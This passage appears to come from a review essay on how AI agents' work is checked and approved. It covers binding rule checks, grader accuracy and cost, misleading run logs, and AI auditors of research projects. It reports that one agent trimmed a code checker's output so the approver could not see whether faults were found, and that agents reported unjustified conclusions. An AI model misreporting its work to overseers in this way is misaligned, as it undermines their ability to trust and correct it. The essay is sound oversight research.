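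A less favorable test by Salas is more informative. In it, MATRIX checked 30 files of documents against a rule for deciding whether a file was complete. Other AI agents had prepared the files and judged them separately. MATRIX blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all 7 complete ones. It had enforced the rule perfectly, but the rule was wrong for these files, so its verdicts did not distinguish complete files from incomplete ones.

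Other systems with binding rules have the same weakness. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested agents on 480 tasks that involved checking public records. An agent that was shown the requirements reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks. Their system, which fixes in advance what evidence would justify each conclusion and rejects any conclusion that lacks it, reported none. But its guarantee depends on having the right requirements. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a similar rule and states that its guarantee holds only if the requirements and the record of evidence are correct.

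### Costs and unreliable evidence

Checking adds little expense or delay when a program is given the exact location to check. The binding check in the storage experiment increased spending by 5% to 17% on the two models for which Orzechowski and colleagues had billing data. Singh and Pawar's three checks added about 0.9 seconds per report.

Review costs more when a model has to find the evidence. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared five ways of grading an AI personal assistant, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 tasks with 2,586 requirements. They measured each grader's accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a grader finds most failures and raises few false alarms. A judge that read only the assistant's response scored 0.65 and cost $76. The researchers' own system, Sauron, scored 0.96 and cost $298, or about $3 per task.

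Access to evidence does not explain all of that gap, since another grader that could inspect both the assistant's log and the resulting files scored only 0.52. Sauron also makes its investigator cite a source for every claim, and a separate step retrieves each source and rejects any claim it does not support. This process could find the mismatch when the assistant had retrieved one total for Amazon purchases but saved another in its report.

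The evidence itself may be incomplete or misleading. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records of coding agents' runs and found 33 with missing or mislabeled entries that could mislead a reader. All but two of the 33 came from one system, SWE-agent. A drafter can also select what an approver sees. In one of the real sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reduced the output of a code checker to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms", which doesn't show whether the checker found any faults. An approver that runs the checker avoids this problem.

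### Work that a program can't settle

Research papers are harder to check because a program can't look up whether a study is sound. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit AI-generated research projects for four flaws, such as reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data. Half of the projects had the flaw in question. From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and a clean verdict multiplied the odds that a project was sound by about 3.2, compared with 1.05 from the paper alone.

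The auditor still flagged 30% of the sound projects. It was also told which flaw to look for, and the researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, so an ordinary reviewer would have a harder task. A newer model might do better, but even a perfect reading of the logs would show only what the system did and left out, not whether the research question was worth asking.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment by giving agents multi-stage analyses in which they sometimes need to stop because the evidence is invalid. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped (plausible range 31% to 61%). Three AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts, so replacing the experts with an AI approver would have been risky.

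None of these trials tested approval of a business strategy or a choice of research direction. Such work usually rests on some facts that an approver can check, such as a competitor's prices, and on forecasts that nobody can check yet. In the hypothetical case of the wound dressing, an approver that opened the four sources would expose the laundering, because it would find that they all depend on the manufacturer's one small trial. But if a second agent says that such a trial is enough to change what the hospital buys, that is an opinion, and its value depends on how well the agent's past opinions on similar decisions have turned out.
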